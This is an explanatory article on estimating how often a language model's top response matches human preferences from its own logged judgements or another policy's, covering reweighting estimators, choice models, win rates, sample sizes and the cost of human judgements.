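# Estimating how well a policy agrees with human judgement, without a model of the human, from its own responses or another policy's

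## Policies, human judgements and estimators

Developers often assess a language model by asking people to compare its answers. Evaluation from human feedback uses such comparisons to estimate how often the model's output agrees with what people prefer. The comparisons can be of the model's own answers or, under certain conditions, of answers from a different model that were collected earlier for another purpose, which is called off-policy evaluation. Off-policy evaluation is appealing mostly because it saves people's time, since a computer can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon but people have to judge them one at a time.

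A query is whatever a user submits to the system, and a response is one complete answer to it. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a query. A language model is a policy, since it may answer the same question differently when asked twice and gives some answers more often than others. The probability that a policy produces a given response is called the propensity of that response.

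### A developer with 5,000 old comparisons

Suppose a developer has a log of comparisons for 5,000 queries. For each query, an old model produced two answers and a person marked the better one. The developer has since trained a new model and wants to know how the same people would judge its answers. The new model is the evaluated policy, π. The old model is called the logging policy, π₀, because the log contains its responses.

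Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, describe data of this kind in general form. Each query has L possible responses. The logging policy produces a ranked list of K of them, and a person reorders the list by preference. When K is 2, the person makes a pairwise comparison, as in the developer's log. K is usually much smaller than L because people cannot sensibly rank very many texts. For a language model, L is in principle astronomically large, so Bhargava and colleagues suggest keeping only the L most frequent responses to each query and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

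The log therefore contains the person's whole ordering of the K listed responses but no judgement of the other L − K. If the new model favours an answer that the old model never gave, we cannot work out from the log what people think of that answer.

The developer wants to know the policy value, V(π), which is the probability that the first response in the policy's list is the one the human prefers from that list, averaged over queries.

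### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimator is a procedure that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Suppose the person preferred the answer that the old model had listed first in 3,100 of the 5,000 comparisons. That share, 62%, is a reasonable estimate of the old model's value. Another batch of 5,000 comparisons would give a slightly different share, and the standard error measures how far one batch's estimate typically is from the average over many batches. Here it is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard error. Both fall as data accumulate, but halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

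Now suppose the developer, having no better estimate, uses 62% for the new model too, and that the new model's true value is 70%. Over many batches this estimator averages 62%, which is 8 points too low. The gap between an estimator's average and the true value is its bias. Half a million comparisons of the old model's answers would cut the standard error to 0.07 points, but the bias would still be 8 points.

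An unbiased estimator has no such gap, but its estimate from any one batch can still be far from the true value. Suppose a different procedure reweights the old comparisons, averages 70% over many batches, and has a standard error of 10 points. The developer has only one batch, and it might give 58% or 83%. To combine the two kinds of error, statisticians add the squared bias to the variance and take the square root. The carried-over figure has a combined error of √(8² + 0.7²), about 8 points, against 10 for the unbiased procedure, so on 5,000 comparisons the biased estimator is typically a little closer. With 20,000 comparisons, the unbiased procedure's error falls to 5 points while the other stays at 8. Which estimator is more accurate therefore depends on how much data there is and how far apart the two policies are.

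Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) encountered this distinction at Yahoo!, in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They wanted to use a log in which the site had picked stories uniformly at random to test new ways of choosing a front-page news story. Their "replay" method keeps a visit, whether or not the visitor clicked, if the new algorithm would have shown the same story that the visitor saw, and discards it otherwise. With 20 candidate stories, it keeps about one visit in 20. They prove that, given an infinite log, the click rate over the kept visits is unbiased. They also warn that for algorithms that learn as they go, the estimate need not become more accurate as the number of kept visits grows. For a fixed policy and a finite log, the estimate may be somewhat biased, because the number of kept visits is random, but with high probability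 it is close to the truth once the log is long enough.

The way the log was collected can also introduce bias. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider usage logs in which people pick their own model. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously, so a comparison of average ratings mixes the quality of the models with the tastes of the people who chose them. An estimator that uses only such a log has this bias but low variance, while one that uses only a small experiment with randomly assigned models avoids the bias but has high variance. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six families of estimator, including several that combine the two sources, on summarisation and coding tasks, and found that no family was best throughout. The developer's log avoids this bias only if the people who judged the old model's answers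 had not chosen that model themselves.

### With or without a model of the human, on-policy or off-policy

Estimators for this problem differ in whether they predict what a person would say. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give an illustration from polling. Pollsters contact many people and only some reply. They can estimate how likely a person of a given age, sex and income was to reply, and weight each reply by the inverse of that probability. Alternatively, they can fit a regression that predicts opinions from the available information and use its predictions. The regression is the counterpart of a model of the human, meaning a fitted function that predicts human judgements. In work on language models the usual example is a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. A model-free estimator is one that fits no such function.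 It uses only recorded judgements and, where it needs them, the probabilities with which the policies produce responses. ("Model" in this phrase always refers to the human. The language model is the policy.)

Feedback is on-policy when people judged the evaluated policy's own responses and off-policy when they judged another policy's. Whether a log is on-policy therefore depends on which policy is being evaluated. The developer's 5,000 comparisons are on-policy for the old model and off-policy for the new one.

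Neither choice fixes the other, which leaves four combinations:

| | On-policy: people judged the evaluated policy's responses | Off-policy: people judged another policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **No model of the human** | Count how often the person's favourite is the response listed first | Reweight each old judgement by how much more or less likely the evaluated policy was to produce what the person saw |
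| **With a model of the human** | Fit a function to the judgements, then average its predictions over further responses from the same policy | Fit a function to the old judgements, then average its predictions over the evaluated policy's responses |

Counting is the simplest estimator, but the developer has to pay for new judgements for every new model. Even with on-policy data, a fitted function makes sense if judgements are scarce and responses are nearly free, because it can predict the judgements of responses that nobody has read.

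Choosing an estimator is harder when the responses come from another policy. Dudík and colleagues found that a fitted function typically has more bias and reweighting more variance. One reason for the bias is that the function is fitted without regard to the policy being evaluated, so it may be accurate on the responses that the logging policy favoured but poor on those that matter for the new policy. Reweighting instead requires knowing the logging policy's probabilities. Dudík and colleagues consider this the easier requirement, since the people who ran the old system usually understand how it chose. The variance of reweighting grows when the logging policy seldom gave the responses that the evaluated policy would give, because a few rare records then receive most of the weight. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods.

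Much of the work on human preferences falls in the lower right of the table. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for instance, gives a statistical guarantee for a procedure that learns a reward function from preferences and then estimates the total reward a different policy would collect. Methods that use reweighting can also depend on a fitted reward model and any errors it has. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses weights to refit a reward model to old comparisons as the policy changes during training, because new comparisons from human evaluators would be "both costly and time-consuming".

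### The usual models of human choice

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and covers choices between two options. It gives each option i a positive score sᵢ and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

An answer with score 3 has a 3/4 probability of beating an answer with score 1. Researchers commonly write the score as an exponential, sᵢ = exp(uᵢ), and call uᵢ the answer's utility or reward.

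The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to rankings. The person picks a favourite from the whole list with probability proportional to its score, then picks the next from what remains, and so on:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_{i+1} + \dots + s_K}.$$

If three answers have scores 3, 2 and 1, the person ranks them in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. For K = 2, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Bhargava and colleagues use the same arithmetic, with propensities in place of scores, to describe how a policy draws its list. This use involves no assumption about people. If a policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it lists the first and then the second with probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.3.

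The two models have known weaknesses as descriptions of people. Both satisfy Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. For example, if the answers to a question about a wine stain are "use salt", with score 3, and "use soda water", with score 1, soda water wins a quarter of the time. If a reworded copy of the salt answer is added, also with score 3, the formula reduces soda water's share to one in seven, although a person who cares only about the method would presumably still choose it a quarter of the time. Language models can easily produce such near-copies.

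*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes several changes to the formula. One deals with similar options by assuming that the person first chooses a feature of the options and then an option. Another multiplies every utility by a "rationality coefficient" β, which represents how precise the person is. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at β = 2 the 3-to-1 preference above becomes 9 to 1. Other researchers have assumed that the person follows the formula 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that crowd workers who label data may disagree with one another, and that researchers more commonly fit one average preference for the whole group.

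An estimator that fits a function of this form has the same problems. The plain count and the basic reweighting method avoid them because they use each person's actual choices. Bhargava and colleagues' more refined model-free estimators do assume one property of Plackett-Luce, that a person's preferred order depends on which responses are on the list and not on how the policy arranged them. This assumption is much weaker than the full formula, but people who tend to favour whatever they read first would violate it.

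### From survey sampling to language models

The reweighting idea comes from survey statistics. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator of population totals for samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others. It weights each sampled unit in inverse proportion to its probability of inclusion. A firm with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two firms, and a firm with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts as a hundred. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, consider the estimator important because it showed that unequal sampling still permits unbiased estimation, as long as the probabilities are known and none is zero. Hansen and Hurwitz had an analogous result in 1943 for samples that can include the same unit more than once.

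Websites later had a similar problem, with a recommender in place of the survey designer. A news site can record whether a visitor clicks the story it displays, but not whether they would have clicked a different one. Live trials of a new recommender take engineering effort and may show real visitors a worse page, while a simulator of visitors introduces modelling bias. The replay method, which first appeared in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), avoided both live trials and simulators. In its basic form it required a log of uniformly random choices. Li and colleagues noted that it could also use other randomised logs, but would then discard more data.

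Search engine users look at the top results far more than at the lower ones, so raw clicks overstate the relevance of whatever the old ranking placed first. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) corrected for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user had looked at that position, so a click on a result that one user in four would have noticed counts four times. They proved that this gives an unbiased estimate of how well a new ranking would do, provided every relevant result had some chance of being seen.

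Bhargava and colleagues applied these methods to human preferences over language model responses, in a poster at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment". A preference only places one response above another, while a click in the earlier search-engine work judged a single result. A language model that supplies K responses out of L determines both which responses appear and their order, whereas the earlier ranking methods assumed that the old system affected only the order.

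## The value being estimated

Bhargava and colleagues give a policy one point when the response at the top of its list is also the one the person likes best on that list, and nothing otherwise. The policy value is the average number of points. Let A = (a₁, …, a_K) be the list that the policy produces for a query x, and let a\*₁ be the person's favourite among those K responses. The mean reward of the list is

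$$r(x, A) = P(a_1^{*} = a_1 \mid x, A).$$

This is a probability because two people may pick different favourites from the same list, and so may one person on two occasions. The value averages it over the n queries and over the lists that the policy could have produced for each, weighting every list by its probability π(A | x):

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \sum_{A} r(x_t, A)\, \pi(A \mid x_t).$$

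Bhargava and colleagues treat the n queries as fixed, so V(π) describes how well the policy does on those queries. It applies to other queries only to the extent that the n queries are typical of them.

As in the Plackett-Luce model, the policy draws its K responses one after another from those that remain, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. The probability of a list is

$$\pi(A \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x)}{1 - \sum_{j<i} \pi(a_j \mid x)},$$

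where each denominator is the probability left over after the earlier draws.

A developer can produce such a list by sampling from the language model repeatedly and dropping repeats. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, point out that this can take many draws when the model has only a few likely answers. Their alternative adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of every possible text and keeps the K texts with the largest totals, in descending order. They prove that these lists follow the formula above, and they give a search procedure that finds the K texts without enumerating all the others.

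### An example with three responses

Suppose a query has three possible responses, a, b and c, and a person always prefers a to b and b to c. The evaluated policy π gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the logging policy π₀ gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each list contains K = 2 different responses. For example, π produces the list bc with probability 0.3 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.086.

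| List | Probability under π | Probability under π₀ | Is the first response the favourite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.300 | 0.075 | yes |
| ac | 0.200 | 0.125 | yes |
| ba | 0.214 | 0.086 | no |
| bc | 0.086 | 0.214 | yes |
| ca | 0.125 | 0.200 | no |
| cb | 0.075 | 0.300 | no |

A policy's value is the sum of its probabilities in the three "yes" rows, so V(π) = 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.086 = 0.586 and V(π₀) = 0.414.

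These figures depend on K, so values computed with different list lengths are not comparable. With one response per list, every policy scores 1, since the only response is the favourite. With all three responses on the list, the person always picks a, so V(π) is the probability that the policy lists a first, which is 0.5.

### Reasons for the definition, and a weakness

Bhargava and colleagues give three reasons for using the mean reward. It is the probability that a person chooses the first of K options, which economists' models of discrete choice describe. It resembles Precision@1, a standard measure of how often a search engine's top result is relevant. And it can be estimated without a model of the human, from the policy's own responses or another policy's.

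The third reason is convenience, which is considerable. The comparison with search engines is looser than it looks. Precision@1 normally checks the top result against relevance labels that do not depend on the search engine being tested, whereas V(π) checks the top response against the other K − 1 responses on the list, which the policy also supplied.

As a result, a policy can score well on a list of responses that are all bad. A policy that gives b 90% of the time, c 10% of the time, and never a produces the list bc with probability 0.9. The person prefers b to c, so the policy's value is 0.9. The evaluated policy in the example scores only 0.586, even though half its lists begin with a, the response the person likes best. A policy can raise its value by giving either better first responses or worse second ones.

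Researchers who compare search results face a related difficulty. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) collected over 10,000 preference judgements on passages of text. They consider it pointless to ask which of two passages is better when neither is related to the query, and they assume that someone has already removed the unrelated passages in a separate yes-or-no check. A similar check on the policy's responses would at least reveal when every response in a list was bad, but it would be an additional judgement that the ranking does not contain.

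### Win rate against a reference policy

The obvious remedy is to compare the policy with a fixed opponent. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the total preference of a policy π to a policy μ as the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from μ, averaged over queries. Most people call this the win rate.

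In the example, π has a win rate of 0.695 against π₀, counting two copies of the same response as half a win. The policy that gives only b and c has a win rate of just 0.325 against π, a weakness that can't be seen from its value of 0.9.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that pairwise preference data can support without further assumptions. They prove that only win rates meet two conditions. First, when each competitor always gives one fixed response, the evaluated competitor's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its response. Second, a mixture of two policies must score the correspondingly weighted average of their scores, and the same must hold for mixtures of queries and of opponents. Their definition of "win rate" also includes the average of an increasing function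 of the preference probability.

V(π) does not meet the second condition, because its opponents change with the policy. The policy that gives b and c with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a value of 0.9, and so does one that gives a and b with those probabilities. An equal mixture of the two gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05, and its value is 0.5, because b now usually appears in a list with a. Anyone who accepts Zhang and Ranganath's conditions should prefer the win rate, at least for choosing between policies.

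The win rate also needs no model of the human. The direct method is to have people compare responses from the two policies and count how often they prefer π's. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that a log can be enough if each record contains two independent draws from the reference policy and the person's choice between them. Each record contributes half the ratio of the preferred response's probability under π to its probability under the reference policy. The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate of the win rate, provided the reference policy can produce every response that π can. The paper also gives a version that adds a fitted model.

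In the example, with π₀ as the reference, the ratios for a, b and c are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. When two responses are drawn independently from π₀, the preferred one is a with probability 0.36, b with probability 0.39 and c with probability 0.25. The average contribution is ½ × (0.36 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.695, which is the correct value. This method gives the win rate against the policy that produced the log, so a developer who wants to compare against a different policy needs different data.

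### Latent reward and absolute ratings

Reward models estimate a different value, the reward of each response in a formula such as Bradley-Terry. Researchers call this reward latent because nobody observes it. Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually try to raise the average of this reward over the policy's responses.

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of this reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a query leaves every preference probability unchanged, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes. An average reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Bhargava and colleagues regard this as the main conceptual difference between the reward and their own measure, where 0.586 means that the person's favourite comes first 58.6% of the time.

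In the running example, the person always prefers a to b, and no finite latent reward can represent that preference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry gives a preference probability of 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. They also show that, when Bradley-Terry holds, maximising the average reward is equivalent to maximising the average log-odds of beating a reference policy's responses. On the log-odds scale, raising a response's chance of being preferred from 98% to 99% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, though few people would say the two improvements were equally useful to a user.

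A fitted reward can also become worse at predicting what people choose. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a language model in training gradually produces responses unlike those used to fit the reward model. The reward model's scores keep rising after the responses stop matching human preferences.

Absolute ratings are simpler. If people gave a, b and c five, three and one stars, the evaluated policy would average 3.6 stars, the logging policy 2.4, and the policy that gives only b and c 2.8. Computing the average requires no model of the human, only the ratings. They can't be recovered from a log of comparisons, because someone who gave the same responses three, two and one stars would make the same choices.

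Ratings also have drawbacks. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that assessors compare two items faster and more accurately than they grade items one at a time, and notice finer differences when they see the items side by side. With preferences, the researcher also doesn't have to decide how much better a "highly relevant" result is than a "relevant" one.

| Quantity | What each response competes with | Possible without a model of the human? | Data |
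|---|---|---|---|
| Policy value, V(π) | The other responses on the policy's own list | Yes | Choices from the policy's own lists, or reweighted choices from another policy's lists |
| Win rate | A reference policy's responses | Yes | Comparisons between the two policies, or reweighted comparisons of independent draws from the reference policy |
| Average latent reward | Nothing, but the scale has no fixed zero | No | Comparisons, plus an assumed formula for how people choose |
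| Average rating | Nothing | Yes | Ratings of individual responses |

### Independent draws and long text

V(π) depends heavily on how the policy makes its list. If the policy draws K responses independently instead of sampling without replacement, and the person ignores their order, then every policy has a value of exactly 1/K, leaving aside repeated responses. People do not always ignore the order, but that is a separate problem.

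Independent draws from the same distribution are interchangeable, so the person's favourite is equally likely to be in any of the K positions. It must be in one of them, so the probability of each is 1/K. This holds regardless of the quality of the responses, so an excellent policy and a terrible one both score 50% on pairs.

This matters in practice because, as Zhang and Ranganath note, both responses in a pair often come from the same source in existing open-source preference datasets. Xu and colleagues likewise assume two independent responses from one policy. How often people prefer the first response in such a dataset measures nothing about the policy, although the data may still support an estimate of a win rate. If the draws were independent and the judges ignored order, the developer whose old model had its first answer preferred in 62% of comparisons would have expected about 50%.

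Sampling without replacement avoids the result only because it tends to put more probable responses first. With two responses per list, the list ab is more likely than the list ba by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi(ab)}{\pi(ba)} = \frac{1 - \pi(b)}{1 - \pi(a)}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Suppose instead that a has probability 0.02 and b has probability 0.01. The policy is twice as likely to give a as b, but the ratio is 0.99/0.98, and a comes first in only 50.25% of the lists that contain both responses. More generally, if no response has a probability above 1%, V(π) for pairs is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%, whatever people prefer. Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of comparisons, since the standard error on 40,000 comparisons is a quarter of a percentage point.

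Long text is usually in this position. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure how widely a language model spreads its probability with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step. For a text of N tokens, the effective number of different outputs is the branching factor to the power N. They found that models trained to follow instructions and preferences concentrate their probability much more than their base models do. At the beginning of an output, this training can reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

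Even so, a factor of 1.2 at every token of a 100-token answer would give about 83 million effective outputs. The factor usually declines through a text, so this figure may well be too high, but a factor of 1.05 would still give more than 130. For a typical paragraph, the model would hardly ever repeat itself, so dropping repeats from its samples would change almost nothing and the lists would in effect be independent draws. Very short answers and stock refusals are the likely exceptions, since a single wording of those can have a high probability.

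Bhargava and colleagues suggest keeping only the L most frequent responses and rescaling their probabilities, which can move V(π) away from one half. Suppose a, b and c are long texts with probabilities of 5, 3 and 2 in a billion. Under the original policy, V(π) is practically one half. If we keep only these three texts and rescale, their probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value becomes 0.586. This value is informative about a policy that chooses among the three texts. It describes the language model writing freely only to the extent that those texts represent everything else the model might write.

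### Cyclic and divided preferences

This definition accommodates inconsistent preferences better than rewards do. Someone may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. No set of rewards can represent these preferences, because a would need a higher reward than b, b than c, and c than a. V(π) requires only a favourite from each list the person might see. For pairs, V(π) is the combined probability of ab, bc and ca, which is 0.511.

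Bradley-Terry also restricts preferences that contain no cycle. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A to C with probability 0.778, as Zhang and Ranganath calculate. V(π) does not impose this restriction. How much this matters depends on the people and the task. Xu and colleagues think that real preferences probably violate Bradley-Terry, partly because of intransitivity. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which dedicated assessors' preferences were very nearly transitive.

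Disagreement between people is much more common. In an example from Yan and colleagues, two of the best passages for the question "Who is Jaffe?" are short biographies of different actors with that name. Some assessors will prefer one and some the other. Training assessors may reduce careless mistakes, but it won't remove this disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the probability of a preference as an average over the people who might be asked, and the mean reward in V(π) averages over them in the same way.

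Suppose 60% of people rank the responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them c, b, a. The evaluated policy scores 0.586 with the first group and 0.414 with the second, so its value is the weighted average, 0.517. No policy can score more than 0.6 with these raters, because no response beats another with more than 60% of them. The same 0.6 would be mediocre if all the raters agreed. The average also doesn't show which people the policy disagrees with. A policy that almost always put response a first would score close to 0.6 while giving 40% of people the answer they like least.

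Bhargava and colleagues say that a policy "aligns with human feedback" when its first response is the person's favourite, and they acknowledge that alignment can be defined in many other ways. Their definition measures agreement with the judgements that particular people made on particular lists. Xu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for aligning language models with values such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two senses can conflict. If people prefer a reassuring but false answer to a medical question over an accurate one, a policy raises its value by listing the false answer first.

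## Estimating from judgements of the policy's own responses

When people have judged lists that the evaluated policy itself produced, the developer can estimate V(π) by counting. The estimate is the share of queries on which the first response in the policy's list is also the person's favourite:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}.$$

Here mₜ is 1 when the two responses match on query t and 0 when they don't. Bhargava and colleagues prove in three lines that the estimate is unbiased:

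$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi)] &= \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{A_t \sim \pi}\left[P(m_t = 1 \mid x_t, A_t)\right] \\
&= \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{A_t \sim \pi}\left[r(x_t, A_t)\right] \\
&= V(\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The second and third lines substitute the definitions of the mean reward and the policy value.

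The proof does not use propensities, so a developer can evaluate a model whose owner does not disclose its probabilities. In the example with three responses, someone who counted matches over enough lists would get 58.6% without knowing how likely the policy is to give a, b or c. The proof also needs no support condition, because no second policy is involved. It assumes nothing about how people choose, so the estimate is unbiased for the value as defined even when people have cyclic preferences, disagree with each other or choose carelessly.

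It requires that the lists come from the policy as the developer means to use it, and that people judge every list. If the developer drops ties, the count estimates the policy's value only on queries where people had a clear favourite. If the policy's first response always appears on the left of the screen and people tend to favour the left, the count will also include that bias. The developer can avoid this by shuffling the responses on the screen and recording the policy's original order.

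### Variance and sample size

Let pₜ be the probability of a match on query t. A single judgement on that query has variance pₜ(1 − pₜ). If judgements on different queries are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{t} p_t(1 - p_t) = \frac{V(1 - V) - s^2}{n} \le \frac{V(1 - V)}{n},$$

where s² is the variance of pₜ across the n queries. With V = 0.6 and 500 judgements, the upper limit gives a standard error of √(0.24/500), or about 0.022. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.56 to 0.64.

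The true standard error is smaller if pₜ varies between queries. If pₜ is 0.9 on half the queries and 0.3 on the other half, V is still 0.6 but the standard error falls to 0.017. This smaller standard error applies only to the value on those 500 queries. If they are a random sample and the developer wants the value over all the queries that users might send, the variance is V(1 − V)/n again, because another sample might have contained more of the queries where pₜ is 0.9.

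Comparing two policies takes many more judgements than estimating one value roughly. Suppose the old policy has a value of 0.60 and the new one 0.63. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If each policy gets its own random sample of queries, the standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.63 \times 0.37)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}100$$

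judgements for each policy, or about 8,200 in all.

Putting the same queries to both policies can reduce this number. With separate samples, one policy may happen to get an easier set of queries, and that luck becomes part of the measured difference. With shared queries, much of it cancels. If Y₁ and Y₂ record whether each policy had a match on a query, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_2 - Y_1) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2).$$

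The covariance is positive when the two policies tend to do well on the same queries. Suppose the old policy has match probabilities of 0.9 on half the queries and 0.3 on the rest, and the new policy's are 0.03 higher on both halves. The covariance is then 0.09, and about 2,600 shared queries are enough. The developer still needs a judgement of each policy's list for every query.

| Values to tell apart | Judgements per policy, separate queries | Judgements per policy, shared queries (covariance 0.09) |
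|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 350 | 210 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | 1,470 | 900 |
| 0.60 and 0.63 | 4,100 | 2,600 |
| 0.60 and 0.61 | 37,500 | 23,400 |

Sharing queries could also save nothing. On long text, V(π) for pairs is close to one half on nearly every query, so there are hardly any easy or hard queries whose effects could cancel. If the new policy does well mainly where the old one did badly, the covariance is negative and sharing queries makes the comparison less precise.

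Comparing the two policies' responses directly takes fewer judgements, but it estimates the win rate rather than the difference in V(π). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the approximation n ≈ 2.63/δ² for the number of judgements needed at 90% power, where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. At 80% power the constant is 1.96, so detecting a win rate of 53% takes about 2,200 judgements. A 3-point lead in V(π) doesn't necessarily mean a 53% win rate, because the two measures can even rank policies differently.

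Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the responses of two models. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six had win rates within 10 points of even. Their median distance from even was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Lee concludes that an inconclusive human evaluation often means the researchers collected too few judgements, and is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

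He recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In his worked example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the developer needs 731 judgements. But the pilot's standard error is 7 points, so the true win rate could easily be 53%, which would require about 2,900. A pilot this small can show that a difference is large, but it can't reliably estimate how many judgements are needed when the difference is small.

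### Repeated judges and inconsistent judges

All these figures assume independent judgements. If ten people judge 50 lists each, and some are consistently more inclined than others to agree with the policy, their 500 judgements contain less information than one judgement each from 500 people. With a correlation of 0.05 between judgements by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, which leaves the equivalent of about 145 independent judgements. Lee found almost no such inflation in the Chatbot Arena data, but he checked for correlation between votes on the same query, and queries there seldom repeat. His check does not cover a small panel of paid annotators.

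People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use remembered information, ten participants repeated earlier comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each person had a settled favourite in each comparison and picked it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

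This inconsistency causes no bias, because V(π) is a probability and already allows for it, but it makes policies harder to tell apart. Two policies that would score 0.60 and 0.63 with perfectly consistent judges would score 0.56 and 0.578 with judges like these. Detecting a difference of 1.8 points rather than 3 would take about 11,900 judgements per policy instead of 4,100. These figures are rough, because the 68% comes from only 75 repeated comparisons and is uncertain by several points.

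### The cost of judging every policy afresh

The count applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. A new checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) is a new policy. So is the same model with a different system prompt or sampling temperature, because either change alters the probabilities of its responses. Evaluating m policies with n judgements each takes m × n judgements, so ten checkpoints at 4,100 each would need 41,000. The developer can keep the judgements of an old policy's responses as a baseline as long as the queries and the kind of people judging stay the same.

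Nearly all of the expense is people's time. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that standard off-policy methods assume nobody can run the new policy, whereas anyone with access to a language model can generate new text cheaply, and only expert grades are hard to pay for. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts human-labelled data at $1.30 to $1.55 per sample and fully synthetic data at one to two cents per pair. The synthetic price covers both writing the responses with a small model and labelling them with another, so the writing alone costs less than two cents. The human price is the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset divided by the number of samples, so it isn't current. At that price, the comparison of 0.60 with 0.63 would cost between $10,700 and $12,800.

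A usable label can cost much more than the advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, for $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Preference studies also discard data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Such exclusions are safe only if they are unrelated to which response the person preferred. Removing people because they disagree with the majority would bias the estimate towards the majority's taste.

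Expertise raises the price much further. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers, who took a median of 1.92 minutes over each. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they had recruited them, though much of the work was unpaid. At those rates, a median comparison is worth $4 or $32, and 8,200 of them would be worth about $33,000 or $262,000. Working this quickly may have made the lawyers rely more on length. When the researchers reversed which response in a pair was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better responses. They caution that good legal work may need to be longer.

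Longer documents take longer to compare. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, each comparison of finished work took experts over an hour on average. At one hour each, 8,200 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work.

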